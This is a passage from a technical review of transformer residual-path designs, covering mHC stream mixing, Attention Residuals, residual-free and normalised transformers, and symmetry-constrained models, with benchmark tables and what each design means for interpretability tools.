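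This also brings some inputs closer together. Suppose one input has a feature vector $v$ in the first stream and nothing in the second, and another has nothing in the first and $v$ in the second. The distance between their representations also shrinks to 11% of its original value. Two inputs that differ by the same vector in both streams keep their full distance. The mixing therefore squashes the cloud of points in some directions but not others, much as the stretch distorted the square in the four-point example. A later layer could in principle restore the reduced difference by amplifying it ninefold, but updates written in the meantime may have swamped it.

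In the extreme case, the constraint allows a matrix whose entries all equal $1/n$, which makes all $n$ streams identical in one step. The only doubly stochastic matrices that preserve every distance are permutations, which relabel the streams. Whether a trained mHC model preserves geometry along its residual path therefore depends on the matrices it learns.

### The learned matrices stay near the identity

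Several studies from 2026 found that these matrices do very little mixing. In *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Liu, Zhang and Li (2026) trained 28-layer language models with mHC and two variants of it. In each layer, the largest entry in a row of the mixing matrix was typically between 0.9 and 1 and nearly always on the diagonal. The similarity between streams changed across layers in almost the same way as in models whose mixing matrices were fixed at the identity.

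Liu and colleagues suggest that the doubly stochastic constraint discourages mixing, because averaging streams shrinks the differences between them. They propose a looser constraint that allows negative entries, so that a matrix can rotate these differences without shrinking them, and they report better benchmark scores. Their constraint allows new matrices only when there are at least three streams, because with two, every matrix it allows is already doubly stochastic.

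Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, examined a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 layers, 284 billion parameters and four streams. In layers 0 to 21, each stream took on average about 9% of its content from the other streams at every mixing step. In layers 22 to 42 it took about 2%. They then replaced the learned matrices without retraining:

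| Change to the mixing matrices | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 11.16 |
| Identity in layers 22–42 | 11.37 |
| Identity in layers 0–21 | 15.78 |
| Identity in all layers | 15.88 |
| Average over tokens in layers 0–21 | 11.18 |

The late matrices are nearly dispensable. The early ones matter, but each can be a fixed matrix that is the same for every token.

The jump to 15.78 shows that this model relies on the mixing it trained with, but a better test of whether a model needs mixing at all is to train one without it. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) trained two small language models from scratch with the mixing fixed at the identity in five of every six layers. Perplexity went from 26.22 to 25.93 in the 12-layer model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the 24-layer one. The larger model got clearly worse on one of the other text collections,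 from 50.95 to 55.15.

These results seem to contradict an ablation by Xie and colleagues, in which learned mixing accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 reduction in loss from hyper-connections. The order of their steps may explain this. They started with identity mixing and equal read and write weights, which keep all streams identical. They then added learned mixing, followed by learned reading and learned writing. Any gain from making the streams differ is attributed to whichever component is added first, so the ablation doesn't show what learned reading and writing could do by themselves. In mHC, only unequal writing can make identical streams differ, because mixing averages the streams, and an average of identical vectors is the same vector.

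It is also unclear whether training pulls the matrices towards the identity or just leaves them near their starting values. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) added mHC to a pretrained text encoder. Their matrices started with an average diagonal entry of 0.73 for two streams and 0.48 for four, and stayed close to those values under ordinary training. That training was short, with only one pass over 90,000 question-passage pairs.

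Zhao and colleagues point out that you can't tell from a finished model whether there was little reason to mix the streams or whether the normalisation passed on too little gradient. For two streams, the matrix's sensitivity to its raw entries is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the diagonal entry. This sensitivity is about 25 times smaller at $p=0.99$ than at $p=0.5$, so a matrix that starts near the identity moves away from it slowly.

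Some developers have dropped learned mixing. Zhao and colleagues cite Tencent's Hy4-preview, which has four streams and fixes the mixing at the identity, so every stream is an ordinary residual stream and the layers determine which streams they read from and write to. This fits the early experiments on image classifiers, in which an unmodified shortcut worked better than a scaled or learned one.

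### Choosing among earlier layers

A more radical design gives up the running sum. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, keeps the outputs of earlier layers and lets each layer choose how much of each to read:

$$h_l=\sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{i\to l}\,v_i,\qquad
\alpha_{i\to l}=\frac{\exp\big(q_l\cdot\mathrm{norm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}\exp\big(q_l\cdot\mathrm{norm}(v_j)\big)}$$

Here $v_0$ is the embedding, $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and $q_l$ is a learned vector for layer $l$. The weights depend on the token because the stored outputs do. They sum to 1, which prevents the steady growth of the pre-norm stream. All $q_l$ start at zero, so at first the input to every layer is a plain average of the stored outputs.

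Storing every output takes a lot of memory in large training runs. A version that uses less memory divides the network into about eight blocks, adds up the outputs within each block as usual, and applies the learned weights to the block sums. The Kimi Team trained models of five sizes, with 194 to 528 million active parameters, and fitted curves of loss against computation. At the largest budget, the block version reached a loss of 1.692, compared with 1.714 for the ordinary design. The ordinary design would need 1.25 times as much computation to match the block version.

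They also trained two 48-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens, one ordinary and one with the block version. Only 3 billion of the parameters are active for any token. The new design scored higher on 14 of 15 tests and tied on the other, MMLU-Pro:

| Test | Ordinary residual | Attention Residuals |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 36.9 | 44.4 |
| Math | 53.5 | 57.1 |
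| HumanEval (programming) | 59.1 | 62.2 |
| TriviaQA | 69.9 | 71.8 |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 74.6 |
| HellaSwag | 83.2 | 83.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 52.2 | 52.2 |

The largest gain is on GPQA-Diamond, but the size of that gain is uncertain because the test has only 198 questions. The consistency across tests is better evidence. The design added less than 4% to training time and less than 2% to the time taken to generate text.

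In ablations on a smaller model, the loss was 1.766 for the ordinary design and 1.737 for the full version. It was 1.749 when the learned weights were the same for every token, so more than half of the gain doesn't depend on adapting the weights to content. When layers could reach only the embedding and the eight most recent outputs, the loss was 1.764, and almost the entire gain was gone. Access to distant layers therefore seems to matter most. Even so, each layer usually gives the most weight to the output just before it, and the embedding keeps a noticeable weight throughout the network.

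*Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) compared the designs independently and tuned the learning rate for each. At 1.5 billion parameters, perplexity was 9.48 for an ordinary transformer, 9.26 for the block version of Attention Residuals, 9.25 for mHC and 9.15 for the paper's own design. That design keeps the ordinary residual stream and adds a memory in which each layer stores its output under a short key, so that later layers can look it up.

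In one ablation, *Depth Memory* trained a 400-million-parameter model without the residual stream, so its layers received only what they read from the memory. This model's perplexity was 1.88 higher than the complete design's, while an ordinary transformer's was only 0.78 higher. The memory therefore helps when added to the residual stream but is a poor replacement for it. Attention Residuals can do without the running sum over the whole network, plausibly because it stores earlier outputs or block sums intact. *Depth Memory*'s keys have only eight coordinates, too few to keep dozens of outputs distinct.

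### Making early content stronger or weaker

In an ordinary transformer, the embedding remains a term in the sum at every layer. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Value Residual Learning*, found that later layers still benefit from a second route to early content. Zhou and colleagues add the first layer's value vectors $V_1$, which attention copies between tokens, to those of later layers:

$$V_n=\lambda_{n,1}V_1+\lambda_{n,2}\,H_{n-1}W_n^V$$

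where $H_{n-1}$ is the table of token vectors entering layer $n$ and $W_n^V$ is that layer's value matrix. Models with up to 468 million parameters reached the same loss as ordinary transformers with 16% fewer parameters or 20% less training data. The advantage held at every learning rate they tried, so it is probably not just a matter of faster training.

The benefit depends on which layer the values come from. In an 8-layer model, adding values from the second layer brought no significant benefit, and adding values from later layers could do harm. In one variant, the last three layers had no values of their own and used only the first layer's, yet the loss still fell from 2.739 to 2.696. Formally, the residual stream already contained the information about each token, but the layers evidently couldn't extract it as well from a sum that contained everything else as they could from the first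 layer's values directly.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning*, went the other way and weakened the path that carries early content. They studied image models that learn without labels, and multiplied the shortcut by a factor that falls steadily with depth:

$$h_{l+1}=\alpha_l h_l+f_l(h_l),\qquad \alpha_l=1-(1-\alpha_{\min})\,\frac{l}{L}$$

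With $\alpha_{\min}=0.6$, the factors on the 24 shortcuts of a 12-block encoder multiply to well under 1%, so very little of the input embedding reaches the output directly. The argument for scaling down the shortcuts is that unscaled ones keep copying fine visual detail into deep layers, where the network should be forming more abstract features.

Their main test used a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of photographs. They then measured how well its features identify the 1,000 ImageNet classes:

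| Use of the features | Ordinary shortcut | Weakened shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 27.4% | 63.9% |
| Linear classifier on frozen features | 67.8% | 72.7% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 83.6% | 82.9% |

The first two rows show that weakening the shortcut changed which images are close together far more than it changed what a linear classifier could extract. A linear classifier can give more weight to useful directions, and it did fairly well with the ordinary network, so most of the class information was already there. Nearest neighbours depend on raw distances, which in the ordinary network must have reflected mainly things other than class. The advantage of weakening the shortcut disappeared after fine-tuning.

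Zhang and colleagues gave the network long-range links from encoder to decoder, so that the detail needed to reconstruct the picture could bypass the deep layers. For diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, they included a control with these links and full-strength shortcuts. Adding the links alone lowered the usual error score for generated images from 17.2 to 16.5, and weakening the shortcuts as well lowered it to 11.8.

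The title of Zhang and colleagues' paper is broader than these results support, since image classifiers trained with labels got much worse when He and colleagues halved both the shortcut and the branch. Unlike He and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues leave the branch at full strength, weaken the shortcut gradually, and start each branch's output at zero to keep training stable. For interpretability, their work is the clearest case in which preserving less of the early geometry made a simple readout work better.

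### Which streams can stand in for which

With several streams, a researcher also has to find out which one holds the information of interest. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained an mHC language model with 781 million parameters and four streams and released it publicly. At each layer, they set two streams to zero and measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the KL divergence. They then restored one of the two and calculated how much of the damage this repaired. These are the averages over all layers:

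| Stream still missing | Restoring 0 | Restoring 1 | Restoring 2 | Restoring 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 59% | 75% | 66% |
| 1 | 84% | – | 81% | 82% |
| 2 | 81% | 58% | – | 72% |
| 3 | 71% | 67% | 73% | – |

Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are largely interchangeable, because restoring either repairs most of the damage. Streams 1 and 3 are unequal, since restoring stream 3 without stream 1 repairs 82% of the damage, compared with 67% for the reverse. Losing stream 1 also does the least damage, whichever other stream is restored.

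"Interchangeable" may be too strong a word for streams 0 and 2, because their results are close to what we would expect if each supplied half of the same signal. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so losing both halves would do four times as much damage as losing one, and restoring either would repair 75% of it. If each stream could do the whole job alone, restoring either would repair nearly 100%.

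CKA didn't predict the imbalance. In the middle layers, the streams formed two groups with high CKA inside each group, and streams 1 and 3 were unequal despite their similarity. CKA can't detect such an imbalance if it comes from scale. If stream 3 is always twice stream 1, their CKA is 1. But if later layers add the two together, then by the same square rule, restoring stream 3 repairs 89% of the damage and restoring stream 1 repairs 56%. An imbalance can also arise because later layers weight the streams differently, and CKA can't detect that either because the weights aren't part of the streams.

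The experiment covers a single, fairly weak model, which passed a factual knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 prompts. Setting a stream to zero also gives later layers inputs they never received in training. Other models also use their streams unequally, though in different ways. In the small models that Alimaskina and colleagues studied, one stream supplied most of what the layers read and received most of what they wrote. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a typical layer effectively used two of the four streams. Streams 0 and 1 dominated reading in most of the first half of the model, and streams 2 and 3 in most of the second half.

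### Tools that expect a single stream

Peng and colleagues note that most interpretability methods assume one residual stream. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens all decode one vector per token and layer. An SAE normally reconstructs one such vector, and steering adds a direction to it. With four streams, each method needs a rule for choosing one stream or combining several.

With mHC, a natural way to apply the logit lens would be to decode the current sum of the streams. The mixing matrices leave this sum unchanged, so if the model adds up its streams before the output step, as in the original hyper-connections, decoding the current sum is the same as setting all later updates to zero. If the matrices didn't preserve the sum, a researcher would first have to apply all the remaining ones. This follows from the equations, but it doesn't guarantee that the readout would be sensible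 words.

Steering is harder to adapt. In a model with near-identity mixing, a vector added to one stream stays in that stream, so its effect depends on which later layers read that stream. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a vector added to stream 0 early on might have little direct influence on the second half of the network. Attention Residuals have no running stream to steer. A vector added to one layer's output would reach each later layer with a different weight, and could also change those weights. The weights directly record how strongly each layer draws on each earlier one, which an ordinary transformer doesn't do. This record may help explain a model's behaviour, but that is still conjecture.

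Crosscoders adapt more easily, since they already reconstruct several sources from one set of features. Alimaskina and colleagues trained them on all four streams of their small model, at every second layer, and assigned each feature to the stream in which its direction was longest. From layer 4 onwards, most features were assigned to the dominant stream. If this holds generally, a researcher could study only that stream and miss little. But reconstructing a stream with longer vectors takes longer feature directions, so the rule favours the dominant stream even when a feature is equally clear in all four.

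Alimaskina and colleagues also reduced the dominance by giving each copy of the embedding its own learned scaling at the start. This made the streams' lengths more equal and lowered perplexity from 26.22 to 25.65. They did not report whether the features became easier to understand. These studies measure how models use their streams, but none compares how well lenses, probes or SAEs work on a multi-stream model and a matched single-stream one.

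### Giving streams different jobs

Researchers can try to assign each stream a function rather than discover what it does. Agarwal and colleagues did this for text search by training an encoder on two objectives, matching exact words and matching meaning. In the specialised version, each objective used its own half of the final streams, while in the control, both used the average of all streams.

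On 13 search benchmarks, specialisation raised the smaller encoder's average ranking score (on a scale of 0 to 1) from 0.431 to 0.449 with two streams and from 0.441 to 0.453 with four. Its score improved on nine benchmarks and got worse on the other four. A larger encoder gained a similar amount from specialisation. The benefit was just as large when Agarwal and colleagues retrained the four-stream models with identity mixing, so it must come from how the layers read from and write to the streams.

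The streams in the two-stream model differed only near the end, with their cosine similarity falling to about 0.3 in the last layer. The control's streams remained highly similar throughout, as the two-stream example would predict. With a diagonal entry of 0.73, each mixing step multiplies the difference between two streams by 0.46, leaving less than a thousandth of it after ten steps. In the specialised model, the last matrices moved close to the identity, which allows differences between streams to persist.

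CKA between the specialised streams nevertheless stayed close to 1. One stream could be nearly a rotated copy of the other, or each could contain a different constant vector. Different constants would lower the cosine, which Agarwal and colleagues computed from vectors averaged over tokens, but they wouldn't change CKA, which subtracts the mean. The low cosine is therefore weak evidence that the two streams hold different information about a text.

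The gradients are more informative, because in the upper layers each objective's training signal became concentrated on its own streams. The assignment therefore did shape what the network learned there. Knowing the purpose of each final stream in advance gives researchers a starting point that an ordinary model doesn't. However, information about exact words could easily end up in both sets of streams, because the last MLPs read mainly from the word-matching streams and wrote mainly to the meaning-matching ones. Training probes for individual words on the meaning-matching streams would show how much of that information they contain.

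## Networks constrained to keep distances or a common frame

Most of the evidence so far comes from measuring networks after training. Building a geometric property into a network and comparing that network with an ordinary one is closer to a causal test, and researchers have done this for two separate properties. Some designs preserve distances or lengths, though their layers may still rotate the representation into new directions. Others force all layers to use the same coordinates, but distances can still change a lot.

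### Orthogonal starting weights

A random network at the edge of chaos keeps small squared distances the same on average, but the average hides large differences between directions. Take a wide linear network whose square weight matrices have Gaussian entries of variance $1/N$, where $N$ is the width. The mean squared singular value of its Jacobian is 1 at any depth. The geometric mean of the $N$ singular values $s_i$ is much smaller, because the product of a matrix's singular values is the size of its determinant, and determinants multiply from layer to layer:

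$$\Big(\prod_i s_i\Big)^{1/N}\approx e^{-L/2}$$

After ten layers this is 0.007, while the largest singular value is about 5.3. The network stretches a few directions and flattens most of the others.

A network has dynamical isometry when all the singular values of its Jacobian are close to 1. Such a network roughly preserves small distances in every direction, and gradients stay about the same size as they propagate backward. Orthogonal matrices have singular values of exactly 1, and so do their products, which is why Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli proposed orthogonal starting weights in 2013.

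Nonlinear layers make distances harder to preserve. For a typical input, ReLU sets about half of the coordinates to zero, so about half of the layer's singular values are zero regardless of the weights. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so a tanh network with orthogonal weights and small inputs can come close to isometry, as Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli showed in 2017. But an almost linear network gains almost nothing from its depth, so training has to move it away from this starting point.

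In 2018, Xiao and colleagues used orthogonal weights to train plain convolutional networks with 10,000 layers. This shows that gradient descent can work at such depths without residual connections, but it doesn't show that the extra layers are useful. In 2020, Qi and colleagues kept the layers of image classifiers close to isometric throughout training. Their plain networks did well on ImageNet but needed skip connections to match standard residual networks. Near-isometry therefore provided much, but not all, of the training benefit of residual connections.

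### Transformers without shortcuts

Attention is harder to make isometric than a convolution. Attention averages tokens, and this averaging, like the mixing of streams in mHC, preserves every distance only if it merely reorders the vectors. In *Always Skip Attention* (Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025), image transformers failed to train without the skip connection around attention, but still worked reasonably well without the skip connections around their other parts.

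In 2023, Bobby He and colleagues modified attention to keep token representations from becoming identical in transformers without skip connections, but these models needed about five times as many training steps to match transformers with skip connections. *Cutting the Skip* (Ji, Martens and colleagues, 2025) closed much of that gap by changing only the initial weights, though the method worked less well beyond 12 layers.

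In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) trained a residual-free transformer with 24 layers. They initialise the query and key matrices to be almost the same, so that each token attends mostly to itself. The product of the value and output matrices is roughly a multiple of the identity, and the MLP matrices are orthogonal. They also make attention softer with depth and use KL Shampoo, an optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole and so disturbs its orthogonality less than Adam does.

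They trained each model on about 13 billion tokens and averaged its accuracy over eight common-sense tests. They then rounded the weights to 8 bits and the activations to 8 or 6 bits, which makes a model cheaper to run:

| 24-layer model | Accuracy at full precision | With 8-bit activations | With 6-bit activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, AdamW | 44.9% | 36.9% | 38.0% |
| Residual, KL Shampoo | 45.2% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
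| No residual, KL Shampoo | 43.5% | 42.9% | 41.4% |

At full precision, the model without residual connections scores 1.7 points below the better residual model. Random guessing would score about 35% on these tests, so the gap is roughly a sixth of the better model's accuracy above chance. The model without residual connections also trained more slowly, at 1.70 steps per second compared with 4.77 for the residual model with AdamW. Most of the slowdown came from the optimiser, since the same design ran at 4.60 steps per second with Muon, which needs less computation. However, it ended with a higher loss when trained with Muon.

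The shortcut-free model has the advantage after rounding because it lacks extreme values. Its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus the Gaussian value of 3) was 0.26 at layer 16, while both residual models had sharp peaks and extreme outliers. Ji and colleagues explain this with a version of the central limit theorem. If an orthogonal matrix mixes $d$ independent coordinates evenly, it divides their excess kurtosis by about $d$. A residual connection instead carries an unusual coordinate forward unmixed. Replacing AdamW with KL Shampoo reduced the outliers in the residual model but did not remove them, so the optimiser, which Elhage and colleagues suspected, may be only part of the cause.

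This design helps interpretability because, without extreme coordinates, a similarity score is less likely to depend on a few large numbers. But the orthogonal MLP matrices mix the coordinates at every layer, and no skip connection carries the old coordinates forward. A probe trained at layer 10 could therefore fail at layer 11 even if layer 11 preserved every distance.

*Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026) replaces the usual averages in attention with an orthogonal mixing of tokens. Its small image transformer, with neither skip connections nor layer normalisation, generalised as well as an ordinary one and trained almost as fast, though the paper describes these results as "not extensive". *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026) removes residual connections only from the encoder of an image generator. The decoder reads features from several depths, so the deeper encoder blocks don't have to retain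 every detail. Zhang and colleagues weakened the shortcuts in their image models for the same reason.

### Hidden states on a sphere

Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *nGPT*, kept the residual connection but fixed the length of the hidden state. Every hidden state in their normalised transformer has length 1, and so does every vector that makes up the weight matrices. A block proposes a point on the same sphere, and the hidden state moves part of the way towards it:

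$$h\leftarrow\mathrm{Norm}\big(h+\alpha\,(h_{\text{block}}-h)\big)$$

Here $h_{\text{block}}$ is the output of attention or the MLP, rescaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is a learned step size for each coordinate. Norm rescales the result to length 1.

Normalizing nGPT's hidden states to unit length stops the residual stream from growing, but it doesn't preserve the distances between inputs, because two points can still move together or apart on the sphere. In the 24-layer model, the step size $\alpha$ averaged 0.25 for attention and 0.37 for MLPs. If a block's output is perpendicular to the hidden state, these steps turn the state by about 18 and 30 degrees. If every output is also perpendicular to the embedding and to all earlier outputs, the final state has a cosine of only 0.008 with the embedding. An ordinary stream that added 48 perpendicular updates, each as long as the embedding, would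 keep a cosine of 0.14. On these assumptions, nGPT loses its early content faster than an ordinary transformer does.

Models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters needed 4 to 20 times fewer training tokens than ordinary transformers to reach the same loss. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) and *Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) reported smaller savings in later comparisons.

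| Comparison | Saving in training tokens | Extra time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Loshchilov and colleagues, texts of 4,000 tokens | 10-fold | 80% |
| Loshchilov and colleagues, texts of 8,000 tokens | 20-fold | 60% |
| Franke and colleagues, plain baseline | 1.8-fold | – |
| Franke and colleagues, baseline with QK norm | 1.29-fold | 10% |
| Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 30 billion parameters | about 2-fold | 6% |

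QK norm, which rescales only the queries and keys in attention, lowered the loss by 2.1% in a separate test by Franke and colleagues, compared with 3.0% for full nGPT. Most of the gain therefore came from a change that doesn't rescale the residual stream. Franke and colleagues also replaced the exact rescaling after each step with an approximate factor, and the gain stayed at 3.0%. Allowing the weight vectors to be shorter than 1 raised the gain to 3.4%. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to depend on keeping hidden states exactly on a sphere.

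The baseline probably matters too. Franke and colleagues reproduced the published losses at one setting, so a faulty copy of nGPT is unlikely to explain the smaller saving. They mention differences in data, training length and code. The original experiments went through a small dataset up to 50 times, while theirs used each text at most once. According to the notes to Loshchilov and colleagues' public code, storing weights in a 16-bit format harms the ordinary transformer much more than nGPT, so the speed-ups in this code are larger than they should be.

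The 2026 result shows that the design works at a larger scale. After a trillion training tokens, the 30-billion-parameter nGPT had a validation loss of 1.175, against 1.211 for the ordinary version. But Loshchilov and Ginsburg also changed the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule, and warn that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one part. Within nGPT, one change to the optimiser saved 15–20% of tokens. Normalisation may also make tuning easier. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) adjusts nGPT so that a good learning rate carries over to wider and deeper models.

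*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) fixes the length of a network's hidden states, which confines them to a sphere, to study grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. The constrained networks generalised sooner on modular arithmetic but failed to learn how to combine permutations of five objects. Modular addition fits on a circle, where adding a number is a rotation, while the result of combining permutations depends on their order. An imposed geometry may therefore help only when it suits the task.

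### Forcing every layer to use the same coordinates

In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) set out to make a network's algorithm readable, which was not the aim of any of the designs above. They start from the problem that a transformer could carry out a simple algorithm, such as gradient descent, while encoding its intermediate results in a frame that rotates from layer to layer. Its answers would be correct, but its hidden states would look disordered.

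They trained small transformers to classify a point from examples in the prompt. Each prompt has 64 example points, each with seven random coordinates and one of three class labels. Each class has a hidden direction, and a point belongs to the class whose direction it matches best. The directions change with every prompt, and the model must classify one further point without seeing them. Each token has seven coordinates for the point and three for its label, which start at zero for the unlabelled point. The models have one to five layers, each with a single attention head and a residual connection, but no MLPs or normalisation.

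The task stays the same if we reorder the seven feature coordinates in every point, or rename the three classes. Lutz and colleagues force every layer to respect this during training:

$$Z_{l+1}=Z_l+\mathrm{Attn}(Z_lP_l)\,P_l^\top$$

$Z_l$ is the table of token vectors, and the matrix $P_l$ separately shuffles its feature coordinates and its label coordinates. The layer computes its update from the shuffled table, then $P_l^\top$ restores the update's original coordinate order before the residual addition. A layer could learn to undo a fixed shuffle, just as it could a fixed rotation, so Lutz and colleagues draw a new one at random for every layer and prompt. This prevents any layer from giving a particular coordinate within either group a special role.

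The matrix that compares tokens has 10 × 10 entries, but only six numbers can vary if it has to work identically under all these shuffles. Two set the diagonal and off-diagonal entries for features, two do the same for labels, and two govern the links between features and labels. Training then reduced these six to two by bringing three close to zero and tying another to the number of classes. The trained weights barely depend on the shuffles, so the model runs without shuffling.

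### Checking that behaviour stayed the same

A readable model is little help in explaining another model that solves the task differently. Lutz and colleagues therefore compared the probability that constrained and unconstrained models give the correct class, how their outputs change when the unlabelled point moves slightly, and how much each example affects the output.

After averaging over five training runs of each type, the constrained and unconstrained models' probabilities agreed with an $R^2$ above 0.98 on 10,000 tasks. The rank correlation between the two types was above 0.95 for the response to moving the point and about 0.8 for the influence of the examples. Constrained and unconstrained models were about as similar as two unconstrained models from different training runs. The correlations fell to nearly zero when the models received different prompts. The two types also matched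 in accuracy across a range of depths, prompt lengths and numbers of features.

These checks are strong evidence that the two types of model compute almost the same function, but weaker evidence that the unconstrained model takes the same steps, because different steps can produce the same function and therefore the same response to small changes. Comparing hidden states layer by layer, after allowing for a change of frame, would test this more directly.

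It is also unclear how much the original models' frames rotated. Attention can add only weighted averages of the example tokens, and the unlabelled point can't attend to itself. Attention therefore can't easily rotate a token's existing vector, which the residual connection carries forward in the old frame. The untidy weights may come more from small, uneven preferences for particular coordinates than from a full rotation.

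### The algorithm in the weights

With two numbers for each matrix, the model's computation fits in three equations. $X_l$ holds the features at layer $l$ and $Y_l$ the labels, after subtracting each token's average over the classes:

$$A_l=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\alpha_lX_lX_l^\top+\gamma_lY_lY_l^\top\big)$$

$$X_{l+1}=X_l+\alpha'_lA_lX_l,\qquad Y_{l+1}=Y_l+\gamma'_lA_lY_l$$

Each point attends to examples with similar features and labels, adds a weighted average of their features to its own, and updates its label with the same weights. The unlabelled point updates in the same way, but its label starts at zero, so at first its weights depend only on features.

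For example, suppose the unlabelled point is at (1, 0), with a class 1 example at (2, 0) and a class 2 example at (0, 2). Lutz and colleagues use $\alpha=1$, $\gamma=5$, $\alpha'=0.08$ and $\gamma'=0.1$ in a simulation. With these values, 88% of the point's attention in the first layer goes to the class 1 example. The point moves to about (1.14, 0.02), and its label shifts slightly toward class 1. In the next layer, its new position and label raise that share to 94%.

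The points themselves move, so this isn't gradient descent on a fixed set of points, which some earlier work on similar tasks had proposed. Lutz and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the unlabelled point's margin, the gap between its match with the correct class and its match with the others, grows at least in proportion to $(1+\alpha')^l$. At $\alpha'=0.08$, the margin would more than double in ten layers. So the layers share a frame but change distances to separate the classes, much as image classifiers do.

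The equations reproduce the unconstrained model's outputs with an $R^2$ of about 0.9, so they miss some of its behaviour. They also led to the prediction that if points move towards similar points, unlabelled examples should help to locate the classes. Lutz and colleagues trained a new model on prompts with eight labelled examples and up to 120 unlabelled ones. Accuracy rose from about 75% to over 80% as they added unlabelled examples, and a control showed that the gain didn't come merely from having more tokens. The same pattern of weights appeared in this model, when 30% of the labels were wrong, and in a task where each point belongs to the nearest of several centres. The equations predicted what a change to the input would do, which is close to the most demanding test of interpretability.

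### From small tasks to language models

Lutz and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are synthetic and have obvious symmetries. Language has no comparable symmetry that researchers could impose on every layer. Requiring a language model to work identically whenever the same shuffle is applied to its residual stream coordinates at every layer would be ruinous. Each 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would have one value along its diagonal and another everywhere else, leaving two free numbers out of nearly 17 million. The constraint was harmless in the small models because the best solution already had that form.

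Language models also have MLPs and several attention heads per layer. Jeong and colleagues found that nonlinear MLPs already limit how freely layers can change frames. Forcing a common frame might therefore remove less disorder in language models. A symmetry might still help researchers study one narrow ability, such as solving a task in which names or symbols are interchangeable, but the rest of the model would need to be free to distinguish between them.

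Readable mechanisms can also emerge without a hard constraint. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers with MLPs, normalisation and residual connections to recognise three-dimensional shapes from clouds of points, and showed them rotated, shifted or rescaled copies. After training with 16 rotated copies of each shape, attention patterns hardly changed when a new shape was rotated, as would be expected if the models compared points by their dot products, which don't depend on the orientation of the frame. Santos-Escriche and colleagues also note that exact constraints are harder to implement and scale, and can be too restrictive when a symmetry is only approximate.

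Lutz and colleagues' comparison of weights comes closest to measuring interpretability with and without an imposed frame. Their constrained model kept nearly all its accuracy when they replaced the entries of each matrix with only four distinct values. This measures how simple the weights are, but not how well a researcher could recover the algorithm from either model. The nGPT studies measure loss, speed and properties of the weights, but don't compare how well lenses, probes or sparse autoencoders work. The public nGPT code includes both the normalised and the ordinary transformer, so a researcher could train a matched pair, fit the same tools to both, and test whether a direction found at one layer works better at the next layer in the normalised model than in the ordinary one.
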